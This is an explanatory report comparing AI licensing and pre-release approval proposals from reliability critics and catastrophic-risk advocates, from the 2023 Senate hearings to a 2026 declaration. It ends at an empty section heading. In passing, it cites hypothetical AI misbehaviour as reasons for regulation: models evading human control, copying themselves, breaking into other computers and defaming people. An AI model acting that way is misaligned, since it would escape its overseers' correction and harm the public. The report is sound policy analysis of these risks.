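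Some accounts of the hearing nevertheless described IBM as supporting licenses. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that all three witnesses had advocated them. Akin Gump (2023), a law firm, wrote in a memorandum that day that "witnesses advocated" a regime of licensing and transparency. The best evidence for this version is Montgomery's exchange with Graham. He asked her whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, and she said, "I don't think so." He then asked whether companies should need a license to produce AI tools, and she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes."

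Montgomery made that concession hesitantly, under questioning, and she did not mention licensing in her written testimony or in her answer to Kennedy. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) noted that OpenAI and IBM were split over a new agency. Montgomery did agree with Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency. But after the hearing she argued against one in The Hill, writing that it would take years to create and would lack the expertise of existing regulators, such as the Federal Railroad Administration's knowledge of railroads.

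### How the senators responded

Graham endorsed licensing most plainly. He wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licenses, and he told Montgomery he couldn't understand how IBM could oppose such an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said he had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and "absolutely" needed an agency. He had introduced a bill for a digital commission in the House and planned to reintroduce it in the Senate. Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars.

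Pillsbury, another law firm, counted Durbin as a fourth supporter. Durbin said he hoped for a great American agency but worried that it would have no power over AI from abroad. He also doubted that Congress would act in time. "It takes time. Too much time," he said that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve*.

Hirono agreed that AGI would need serious regulation, but said she couldn't picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. When Altman suggested labeling AI-generated images, she replied that Congress could require labels without a licensing scheme.

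Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he included the FDA among the agencies with that record. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, made a similar complaint about the existing regulators that IBM wanted to rely on, and Montgomery agreed that they lacked resources and some of the legal powers they needed.

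Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent, because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue its makers in federal court. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool, but said that a case can take a decade and that nobody knew how existing law applied to misinformation produced in bulk. Andrew Tutt had made a similar argument about slow lawsuits when he proposed his agency. Hawley answered Marcus that the threat of a suit was itself powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion.

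Blumenthal suggested that the duty of care IBM favored fitted Hawley's idea of a right to sue, and Montgomery said that was "exactly right". Three weeks later, however, Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, asked Congress to provide for enforcement through expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action". That September, Hawley and Blumenthal combined their approaches in a framework that included licenses for some AI developers and a right to sue.

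## What did critics of unreliable AI want developers to prove?

Gary Marcus wanted developers to prove that a system's benefits outweighed its risks before they released it to a mass audience. He explained this briefly at the Senate hearing and developed the argument in articles, written answers to the senators and a 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*. Two research groups that shared many of his worries, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, then studied what AI regulators could copy from the FDA. They disagreed on whether a regulator could sensibly approve a general-purpose model.

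### From a false answer to a rule about release

Marcus began by saying that language models break up enormous amounts of text and reassemble the pieces into statistically likely sentences, without checking whether the sentences are true. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview about the book, he gave the example of a chatbot that invented a pet chicken for him named Henrietta. He had predicted such errors, which researchers call hallucinations, in a 2001 book.

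He also raised the problem of scale. A human adviser who gets a fact wrong misleads a few clients, but a chatbot can repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. If a million people ask a question and the chatbot gets it wrong 1 percent of the time, 10,000 people get a wrong answer. Scale also helps people who want to spread falsehoods. Marcus warned in *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech* that outsiders would use the new systems to influence American elections.

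Users often cannot tell when a system has gone wrong. Marcus and a co-author found that an image generator asked for an Italian plumber would draw Mario, the Nintendo character. Users would recognize Mario, but if the program copied a little-known photographer's work, they might publish the picture without realizing it, and the photographer could sue them. A chatbot's wrong answers are also hard to spot because they read as fluently as its right ones.

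Many of the resulting harms are hard to detect, and even harder to sue over. Marcus thought a language model screening job applications would probably not recommend a ballet dancer for a programming job, because few dancers had become programmers in the past. The applicant might never learn why the employer rejected them, and no law let outsiders audit the software. Marcus compared AI companies to factories that dumped chemicals in the water and left society to deal with the pollution.

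He also wanted stronger liability laws. In his written answers, he asked Congress to require the "licensing and watermarking" of all deployed generative AI systems, so that victims could trace a harm to its source. Such a license would work rather like a car's license plate, identifying the system without requiring anyone to show that it was safe.

In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) argued that governments needed "at an absolute minimum" an approval process for any AI deployed at large scale, followed by audits from independent outsiders. The company knows most about the system and profits from it, while the public suffers much of the harm from its errors, so the company should produce the evidence first.

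The last step, requiring approval before release, is the hardest to defend. Widespread errors that lawsuits do little to remedy are good reasons for oversight, but mandatory audits or stricter liability might deal with them at lower cost. Keeping a chatbot off the market also hurts the people it would have helped. The case for prior approval is strongest when a harm is hard to notice or undo, as with a hiring tool that quietly rejects thousands of people. It is much weaker for mistakes that users spot and the company fixes within days.

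### How well the evidence supports the argument

Marcus relied largely on examples. He wrote that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had defamed people and misread articles as meaning the opposite of what was written. In the interview with Hendrix, he cited a study in which chatbots gave different results to people who wrote in African American English. These examples show that such errors happen but not how often, which an examiner would need to know to weigh benefits against risks.

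Even careful testing before release would miss some errors. A chatbot might give the right voter registration deadline when a regulator approved it, and the wrong one after an election office changed the date. Such errors support Marcus's demand for audits after release better than his demand for approval before it.

Overtrust is harder to measure than error, but a good example is hospitals' reliance on the Epic Sepsis Model, which had seemed highly accurate in internal tests. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They also describe institutions that are slow to trust new AI. Most tools that predict crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason. So overtrust seems to vary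 a lot by setting, and a member of the public with a free chatbot has fewer safeguards than an insurer.

Marcus's technical forecasts have held up less well than his policy argument. One of his favorite examples in 2024 was a chatbot's answer to a puzzle in which a man and a woman with a boat need to cross a river. The chatbot had the man row across alone, leave the boat there and swim back. Marcus suspected, wrongly, that progress was flattening, partly because companies had already used nearly all the text on the internet. AI now solves math problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But a model that can prove a theorem may still get an everyday fact wrong, and people may check a model less often once it is usually right.

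### Marcus's standard of proof

In his written answers, Marcus compared the approval process to clinical trials and to the peer review of scientific papers. The company would submit a safety case to outside experts, who could ask for more data or insist on further safeguards. He thought similar issues arose with large fleets of driverless cars and with robots that deal with the public. He suggested using the FDA's organization chart as a starting point for the agency, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or different dangers, such as cybercrime and market manipulation.

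Marcus told the senators that he saw no way to guarantee teenagers' safety with current chatbots, short of keeping out everyone under a certain age. If the law required a guarantee, no current chatbot open to teenagers would pass. Under Marcus's standard, a company that wanted to offer a chatbot to millions of teenagers could argue that help with homework outweighed an occasional harmful answer, and the examiners would have to decide how many harmful answers were too many. Marcus did not say how they should decide. The FDA has an easier job with a migraine pill, because it can compare the pill's side effects with its effect on migraine. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and the people who benefit from one may not be the people harmed by another.

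Marcus (2023) didn't want to stop research, and warned in a February essay that "an outright ban on even studying AI" could keep humanity from developing transformative technology.

That April, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, Marcus and Anka Reuel, an AI governance researcher, called for a neutral, non-profit global agency. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they cited the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization as precedents. The first can inspect nuclear sites, while the second mainly advises states. An AI agency modeled on the first could check what developers were doing, but one modeled on the second would leave enforcement to national governments. The Reason Foundation attacked the idea in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free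 speech, politicize AI*, warning that governments could end up monitoring how people used AI and punishing uses they had not approved.

In 2023 Marcus focused on how many people a system would reach when deciding whether it should need approval. In late 2024, at a talk in Seattle covered by GeekWire, he wanted an FDA-like process for "a new form of AI that has considerable risks". That wording could cover a risky new system with few users but leave out a familiar chatbot with 100 million. He was speaking informally, though, and may not have meant to drop the earlier test.

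Marcus also relied more on the example of aviation, saying that airliners are safe because separate rules cover how companies design, test and maintain them and how officials investigate accidents. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) includes "layered AI oversight" among its eight policy suggestions, according to Penguin Books Australia. He told The Deep View that regulation sometimes fosters innovation, and gave seat belts as an example. In *AI in the Crosshairs*, a critical review, Rosen praised Marcus for recognizing that AI is harder than people think but wished he had shown the same humility about AI policy.

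Marcus told the Seattle audience that his proposals were unlikely to pass soon because of the change of administration. In his book, he suggested that consumers boycott generative AI in the meantime. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who shared the stage, doubted that consumers could, since Microsoft had put AI even into Notepad and Paint.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's two approvals

Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein worked out a much more detailed scheme in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). They reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts, though they acknowledged that many of the experts may already have strongly supported an FDA-style system.

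They started from the FDA's treatment of Class III medical devices, its highest-risk category. They concluded that foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies build products on, were at least as complex as those devices, more novel, and potentially as severe in their risks. They wanted regulators to approve a model before its wide release, and then to approve each use of it in critical or high-risk fields.

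They wanted the first approval to cover the model itself because its risks could spread to the products built on it. When criminals used GPT-4 to write code for phishing (tricking people into giving up personal information), it was unclear whether the risk had arisen in training or only once the public could make such requests. Either way, other companies might build the model into many products, and a regulator that waited for those products would have to deal with the same flaw in each one.

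The developer would have to supply most of the evidence. It would document its training data, evaluate the model's capabilities and risks, and submit the results of its own tests. It would also need a third-party audit. Regulators could add a "sandbox", a small, supervised release under realistic conditions, as a rough equivalent of a clinical trial. The developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run but would not need its permission.

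The regulator would make the decision itself and consult independent experts and members of the public when the evidence was unclear. Dunlop and Stein wanted the regulator to see the underlying evidence because, in other industries, self-assessments and audits by company-hired auditors had done worse than audits by accredited third parties or governments.

Existing agencies would handle the second approval. If a power company wanted to use an approved model in a critical energy system, the energy regulator would still have to approve that use. It could rely on the earlier review of the model and focus on what might go wrong in a power grid. For a tool that assigned doctors' time based on patients' symptoms, the evidence might include an observational study of how well it did so.

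The plan's main weakness is that nobody had agreed on what a model must score to pass. Dunlop and Stein proposed to start with lighter approval requirements and strong transparency rules, then set firm thresholds once regulators had learned more and agreed on standards. Until then, a regulator could refuse a model without a settled basis, and a developer could reasonably complain that it did not know what it had to prove.

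Approval would have no fixed expiry date. Developers would describe the changes they expected to make. A substantial change outside that plan would trigger new checks, such as an audit or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Developers and the companies using their models would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model if it caused harm or was misused or stolen. Dunlop and Stein left open whether a full recall was feasible. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

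They also worried about cost, since a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can afford. They pointed to Europe's medicines regulator, which gives small companies advice and charges them lower fees. Its approval rate for small applicants rose from 40 percent in 2016 to 89 percent in 2020. The advice may have helped, but the figures alone cannot show how much.

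### The AI Now Institute and proof that AI works

The AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether AI needed its own FDA. Its interim memo (AI Now Institute, 2024) concluded that FDA-style review would translate best to finished applications. Unlike *Safe before sale*, the full study, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024), treats approval of the underlying models as a potentially intractable problem. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, and its maker seldom makes a claim specific enough to test.

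The institute thought AI policy had concentrated on safety and neglected efficacy, meaning whether a product does what it is supposed to do. Every AI system may cause some harm, and a regulator needs evidence of the benefits to judge whether that harm is worth accepting. Red teaming doesn't supply this evidence, because it looks only for faults. The institute expected that a serious test of efficacy could threaten the existence of some AI products, because researchers often fail to reproduce published machine learning findings.

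The FDA and a drug's manufacturer agree on an "end point", the outcome that a trial will measure. A regulator could ask the maker of a hiring tool to show, for example, that people chosen with it do better at their jobs than people chosen without it. But an employer might be satisfied with a tool that saves money, even if it unfairly rejects good applicants who never agreed to its use. The institute therefore wanted measures of benefit to cover more than profit and to account for the people companies use AI on.

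It saw another benefit in requiring proof. According to the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. If the same is true of AI, requiring approval could produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise pay for. Developers of general-purpose models would at least have to document the models and their training data, so that companies building on them could test their own products properly.

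The institute did not specify when an AI product should lose its approval. It found that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale, and expected AI to be even harder to monitor because the systems change often and combine parts from several companies. AI developers also face few of the other pressures that drugmakers do. Drugmakers have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, since they will need its approval for their next product, and doctors and insurers can refuse a drug they think doesn't help.

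| | Marcus | Ada Lovelace Institute | AI Now Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a regulator would review | Systems headed for large-scale release | Foundation models, then high-risk uses of them | Finished applications, if lawmakers choose this approach |
| Main evidence | A safety case showing that benefits outweigh risks | Documentation, the developer's own tests and a third-party audit | Evidence that the product works as well as evidence of safety |
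| Who would judge it | Outside experts and a new agency | A regulator for the model and existing agencies for its uses | Left open |
| What could reopen or end approval | Audits after release, with power to recall | A substantial change, harm, misuse or a security failure | Left open, with continued monitoring |

### Reliability critics who did not favor licensing

Many people who worry about unreliable AI do not want the government to license it. The AI Now Institute took no position on whether the United States needed a new AI agency, and warned that premarket approval could become a box-checking exercise or help companies capture the regulator. When it asked whether AI needed an FDA, many of its experts answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." Narayanan and Kapoor, who have written at length about AI products that do not work as advertised, reject licensing. Nicholson Price had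 earlier preferred disclosure and evidence from real patients to the FDA's usual methods.

Some critics also doubt that developers could supply the proof. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that lawmakers wrongly assume benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can establish AI's safety as crash tests do for cars and clinical trials do for drugs. If they are right, a regulator that required proof as strong as a clinical trial's would have to reject every general-purpose model, while one that accepted benchmark scores would approve models without enough evidence that they were safe.

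## What did advocates worried about catastrophe want licenses to control?

Most catastrophic-risk advocates wanted licenses to control the release of the most capable AI models, and many also wanted to control who could train, store or privately use them. They thought that a review just before release, like the one Gary Marcus had asked for, could come too late to prevent theft or private misuse. They disagreed about how much a developer should have to prove. Some thought the science so weak that governments should halt development instead of licensing it.

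### Why they wanted control before release

The argument for licensing starts with harms that nobody can pay for. When a chemical plant explodes, the law can make the owner or an insurer compensate the victims, and that prospect gives owners a reason to be careful. But insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can put things right afterwards, as an opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, pointed out in autumn 2026. Money cannot do that for an engineered pandemic that kills a large part of humanity, and shareholders never lose more than they invested. Matthew Scherer had conceded as much in 2016.

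Developers may also not know everything their models can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but its skill at a particular task, such as answering questions in Farsi, can jump. Users also find abilities that the developer missed. They discovered, for example, that language models solve harder problems when asked to reason step by step. A model can also do more with a search engine or a calculator than without one. Some researchers dispute that abilities appear suddenly. The argument doesn't depend on sudden jumps, though, because it only requires that developers sometimes learn after release that a model can do something dangerous.

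Developers may be unable to take back a model after releasing it. The leading models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta announced the language model LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites outside Meta's control. Thieves can also take a model before its release.

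If all this is right, the last reliable chance to prevent the harm is before release, or before training if the model might leak or do damage inside the company. The argument shows that a mistake could do extreme harm, but not how likely any given model is to cause such harm. Anderljung and colleagues thought the models already on the market in 2023 did not appear to have such dangerous abilities, and that licensing them could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

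The second step is also in tension with the conclusion. If some abilities stay hidden until millions of people use a model, a government examiner may miss them just as the developer did. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could respond by releasing models gradually and keeping the power to withdraw them, but someone who thinks it likely has reason to oppose any release, and perhaps any training, until the tests improve.

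### Licensing as one option among several

*Frontier AI Regulation* is a white paper with 24 listed authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. The paper proposed that governments start by helping to develop safety standards and requiring developers to report what they were building. To make developers follow the standards, a government could then choose among voluntary certification, a supervisor that could issue fines, and licenses. The paper described licensing as suitable only for the riskiest activities, where weaker methods looked inadequate.

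The rules would cover general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. As a rough first test, the authors suggested a threshold for the computation used in training, perhaps 10^26 operations, which was probably more than anyone had used by then. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law. It also left out specialized systems, such as a drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers used it to design poisons. The authors preferred targeted laws for such systems because their makers can more easily foresee the harm.

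For a deployment license, a developer would have to show that it had met the safety standards. It would test the model for dangerous abilities, check how reliably the model did what people intended, and let outside experts examine it. The paper suggests how the findings might affect release:

| What the assessment finds | Example in the paper | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
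| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as people do but has no new ideas | Release it, limit who gets the weights, and watch it for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps invent vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
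| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

The assessors would count only the danger the model added. If anyone could already find instructions for a weapon easily, a chatbot that repeated them would matter less. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment about every three months and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly. Withdrawing a model is hard once its weights are public, so the authors advised against publishing them until doing so looked safe.

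Anderljung and colleagues also consider a development license, which would cover the theft of models and their use inside the company. Some companies may never sell their models, preferring to use them to invent things and sell the inventions. To get this license, a company might have to protect its models from thieves, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. They compare it to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights, and to the American program that inspects laboratories holding dangerous pathogens.

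Examiners cannot test a model before it exists, so a development license would be better evidence that a company is careful than that its next model is safe.

### Three witnesses in July 2023

On July 25, 2023, three more witnesses testified about AI to the Senate subcommittee where Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency ten weeks earlier. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for work on the methods behind modern AI. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All three had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

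Bengio wanted to license companies and the people who worked with highly capable systems. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he compared these workers to airline pilots and people with security clearances, whom the authorities select for skill and trustworthiness. Only license holders could have the source code and weights of models above a certain level of competence. Even a company's own engineers would need permission, and nobody could publish the weights of the most capable models. Bengio had long supported open-source software, but he worried that criminals could cheaply adapt a powerful model that someone else had paid to train.

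Developers would have to document a safety analysis before training, before deployment and throughout a model's use, and auditors could check it. Developers would also have to register models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Bengio wanted governments to ban powerful systems that were "not convincingly safe", and to apply more scrutiny than they do to drugs or nuclear plants. He saw that this could give great power to a few licensed corporations, so he wanted a substantial share of the license holders to be bound to serve the public.

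Bengio estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He did not explain the figure. He also wanted secure laboratories to research defenses, because some people would ignore any rules.

Russell proposed to license the companies that provide AI and to register their hardware, their systems and possibly their large training runs. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he argued that this need not be a great burden, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open and some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Providers would have to prove that their systems met the safety requirements, and Russell accepted that some might be unable to.

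Russell conceded, however, that nobody knew how to write a rule that would identify only the systems that could threaten humanity's existence. He therefore started with behavior that officials could recognize. He wanted a system removed from the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists make biological weapons or defamed real people. It could return once the company showed that the system would never do so again. Russell expected the threat of going out of business to make companies study how their systems work. Each provider would also need a way to shut down a system and all its copies.

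Removal from the market works well for a chatbot that defames people but badly for a program that has already copied itself onto computers its maker does not control. Russell's longer-term answer was to redesign computers so that they would run only software that came with a proof of its safety. These computers would not run an unsafe model even for a thief who had never applied for a license. Russell acknowledged that the switch would be a huge undertaking, but he thought governments might manage it because only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories costing tens of billions of dollars.

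Amodei asked for tests and audits, and did not mind whether Congress created a new agency for them or used existing ones. A new model would have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before its public release, some run by outside organizations and government national security experts. In practice this is premarket approval. But a company could still train a model and use it privately without testing it, because the tests were required only before public release. Amodei dealt with theft separately, by asking the government to help secure the whole supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers.

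Amodei was most worried about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make one. They found that existing models could fill in some of the steps missing from textbooks and Google, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that models might fill in all of them within two or three years, and wanted restrictions in place by 2025 or 2026. He based this forecast largely on his company's own tests, and told the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy.

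Amodei also admitted that it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely, and that wide release creates the risk. He said regulation would be a rubber stamp if officials could not measure the danger. He expected an unsafe model to pass the tests at least once, so he wanted both money for measurement research and a way to recall models.

### Permits, hardware and computing power

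The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, turned these ideas into draft legislation. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) combined permits with hardware monitoring, changes to liability law, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. It sorted AI systems into tiers by risk, so that a simple program would not face the same demands as a frontier model. Hardware monitoring matters to a permit scheme because officials need to know who has enough computing power to train a model without a permit. It can also alert them to models that a company never plans to sell.

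The emergency powers were for dangers that could not wait for the usual procedures. Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, described them as lasting six months. Green-Lowe replied on behalf of the Center, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Even two months is a long time for a company to go without its main product, but emergency powers would be little help against a model that was already spreading if officials could not use them quickly.

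In 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a narrower licensing proposal. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and makers of narrow AI with limited applications. Everyone else would need an independent auditor's validation before getting a deployment permit. The spending limit would have exempted small companies, but also all the leading models of 2023, which cost tens of millions of dollars to train. If training became cheaper, a dangerous model could fall below the limit.

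*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aimed to address the risk of extinction for at least 20 years. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than humans. Below that level, developers would need licenses for training and for computing power. They could deploy a model only after making a valid safety case. National regulators could shut down a training run or permanently revoke a license.

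Licensing computing power would give the government a second way to stop a dangerous project, because officials could act against whoever supplied the computers if a developer trained a model without permission. Training licenses would also cover models a company plans to keep for itself. But the plan relies on regulators independent of politicians, in China as well as in the West, and a government that wants to win an AI race may interfere with its regulator.

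| Proposal | What would need permission | What would trigger the rules | Would they reach a model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide deployment, and possibly development | Potentially dangerous abilities, with computation as a first guide | Yes, if the government licensed development |
| Bengio | Companies, and people with access | A critical level of capability | Yes, because staff would need licenses |
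| Russell | Companies that provide AI | Providing a regulated system | Partly, through registration of hardware and perhaps training runs |
| Amodei | Public release, after tests | A new and more powerful model | Only through security against theft |
| Center for AI Policy | Advanced AI, under permits | Risk tier, and in 2025 also training cost | Yes, through monitoring of hardware |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training, computing power and deployment | Large-scale AI development | Yes, before training begins |

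The chips themselves could enforce a license. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wanted to close off the routes to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. One method he proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is a device on the chip that permits a limited amount of computation and then waits for new permission. Officials could switch off a model by withholding that permission. This would solve part of the recall problem because a stolen copy would stop too, but only if the thief had to run it on chips with the device.

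### A call for licenses in 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its draft prospectus reportedly warned investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Common Dreams piece called for Congress to delay the sale and then make any public offering by a frontier developer conditional on a federal license. To get a license, a company would need independent evaluation before deployment, and would have to accept that the government could pause its training or products and pay into insurance and compensation funds. Companies already public, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, would also need a license for their frontier work.

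The argument for acting before the share sale is that investors would make a later pause much harder. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, and could not cancel about 80 percent of it. Once pension funds owned the shares, millions of households would have a stake in the company's growth. Under the proposal, the power to pause would override any contract for computing.

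But a license that depends on selling shares would miss a developer that stayed private, whose models could be just as dangerous. The compensation funds are also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can compensate for a catastrophe. They make sense for serious but limited harms, such as a cyberattack on a hospital network, while the evaluations and the power to pause would have to deal with the worst cases.

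### Why some preferred a halt

Some advocates worried about catastrophe think nobody can yet offer evidence about the most powerful AI that is comparable to a drug trial. Malo Bourgon led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he told senators that the approach of the past fifty years would not work for general AI, and argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable systems. His colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

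If they are right, a licensing office that did its job would refuse every application to build superintelligence, and a ban would be simpler and safer. Officials with the power to approve applications may face pressure to use it, especially when a company has spent billions and a rival country is close behind. A ban also requires no test to tell safe models from dangerous ones, although someone still has to decide which projects must stop.

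The case for licensing over a halt is stronger if the danger varies from model to model and examiners can learn to recognize it, because a halt would then needlessly keep useful systems from people. Russell, who thought the risks included extinction, also estimated that general-purpose AI would be worth about $14 quadrillion. At the July hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush. His remarks are a reason to doubt that Congress would order a halt, but they have no bearing on whether a license would make superintelligence safe.

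Many advocates wanted both licensing and a pause or ban on the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the six-month pause letter that Marcus signed, was one of them. On the day of the July hearing, Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, asked for authority to pause work on systems beyond GPT-4, registration of computing power, and licenses for deployment. *A Narrow Path* likewise proposes banning superintelligence and licensing less powerful systems.

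*Keep the Future Human* suggests that the White House could begin by asking companies to stop any new training run above 10^27 operations, ten times the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested as a first guide. The request would also cover foreign companies that did business in the United States or used American-made chips. Federal oversight and licensing would follow within about a year. The United States would also urge other countries to take similar steps and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused. The threat is awkward because, if Aguirre is right about the danger, carrying it out would put Americans at risk along with everyone else.

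## Why did the two groups converge on licensing, and where did they part?

Reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates converged on licensing mainly because both wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. Neither group trusted companies to do this voluntarily or thought lawsuits alone would make them. Regret over social media and comparisons with drugs and nuclear plants then made the idea attractive to senators. But the two groups agreed less than they seemed to, because people used "licensing" to mean several different things. They disagreed about which systems should need permission and what developers should have to prove.

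### What they did together

In March 2023, people from both groups signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) listed Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the confirmed signatories. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

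The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, raised concerns held by each group. It asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with untruth and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. Its footnotes cite both "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of ever-larger language models, and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far surpasses human intelligence. The letter called for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, audits, certification, liability, and safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it did not call for licenses.

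Marcus and the Future of Life Institute wanted the pause for nearly opposite reasons. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the May Senate hearing, Marcus said he had signed the pause letter to draw attention to the problems. He wanted more work on trustworthy AI instead of "a bigger version of something we already know to be unreliable". The institute worried about what a bigger version might be able to do. It later wrote that developers did not know what abilities or risks the next generation would have, only that they would be greater. A pause on training addressed the institute's worry better than Marcus's, and he told the senators that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally".

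When the six months ran out, the institute published statements from several signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). Marcus complained that nobody had found a way to keep language models from making things up. Russell recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that success in AI would end human control over the future. By then the institute wanted to require licenses for deploying powerful systems, and developers would get one only by proving that their systems were safe, secure and ethical.

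The two sets of concerns came together most explicitly that October, when Encode Justice, a movement of nearly 900 young people, and the Future of Life Institute sent *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) to eight members of Congress. They rejected any choice between dealing with today's documented harms and preventing a future catastrophe. They proposed a tiered federal license for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems. Independent evaluators would check for bias and manipulation, as well as loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. A developer could deploy an advanced system only after showing that it was fair, safe and reliable and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks.

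This letter is good evidence that the groups could support the same bill, but it combined their demands without settling the conflicts between them. For example, it did not indicate how much bias should keep an otherwise useful system off the market. The organizations also wanted an agency similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. That is an odd model for a licensing office, because in 2016 the agency still had no power to approve self-driving cars before they went on the road.

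The cooperation continued with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Bengio and Russell all endorsed. The declaration calls for two checks. Chatbots would be tested before deployment, "like drugs", to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts or worsen mental illness. Highly autonomous systems would need a review before development unless it was obvious that people could control them. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 74 percent supported the chatbot tests. However, the declaration does not specify who would judge the results or which results would block a release, so it asks for less than drug-style approval.

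Some advocates also saw a strategic reason to cooperate. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, thinks child safety is the most promising way to win testing requirements that could later cover other risks, according to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. An article in Lawfare argued that screening models for present-day harms would make regulators more likely to notice dangerous ones. The office would still need new tests and different experts, because a test for suicidal thoughts in users would not show whether a model could break into a power company's computers.

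### Why they wanted proof before release

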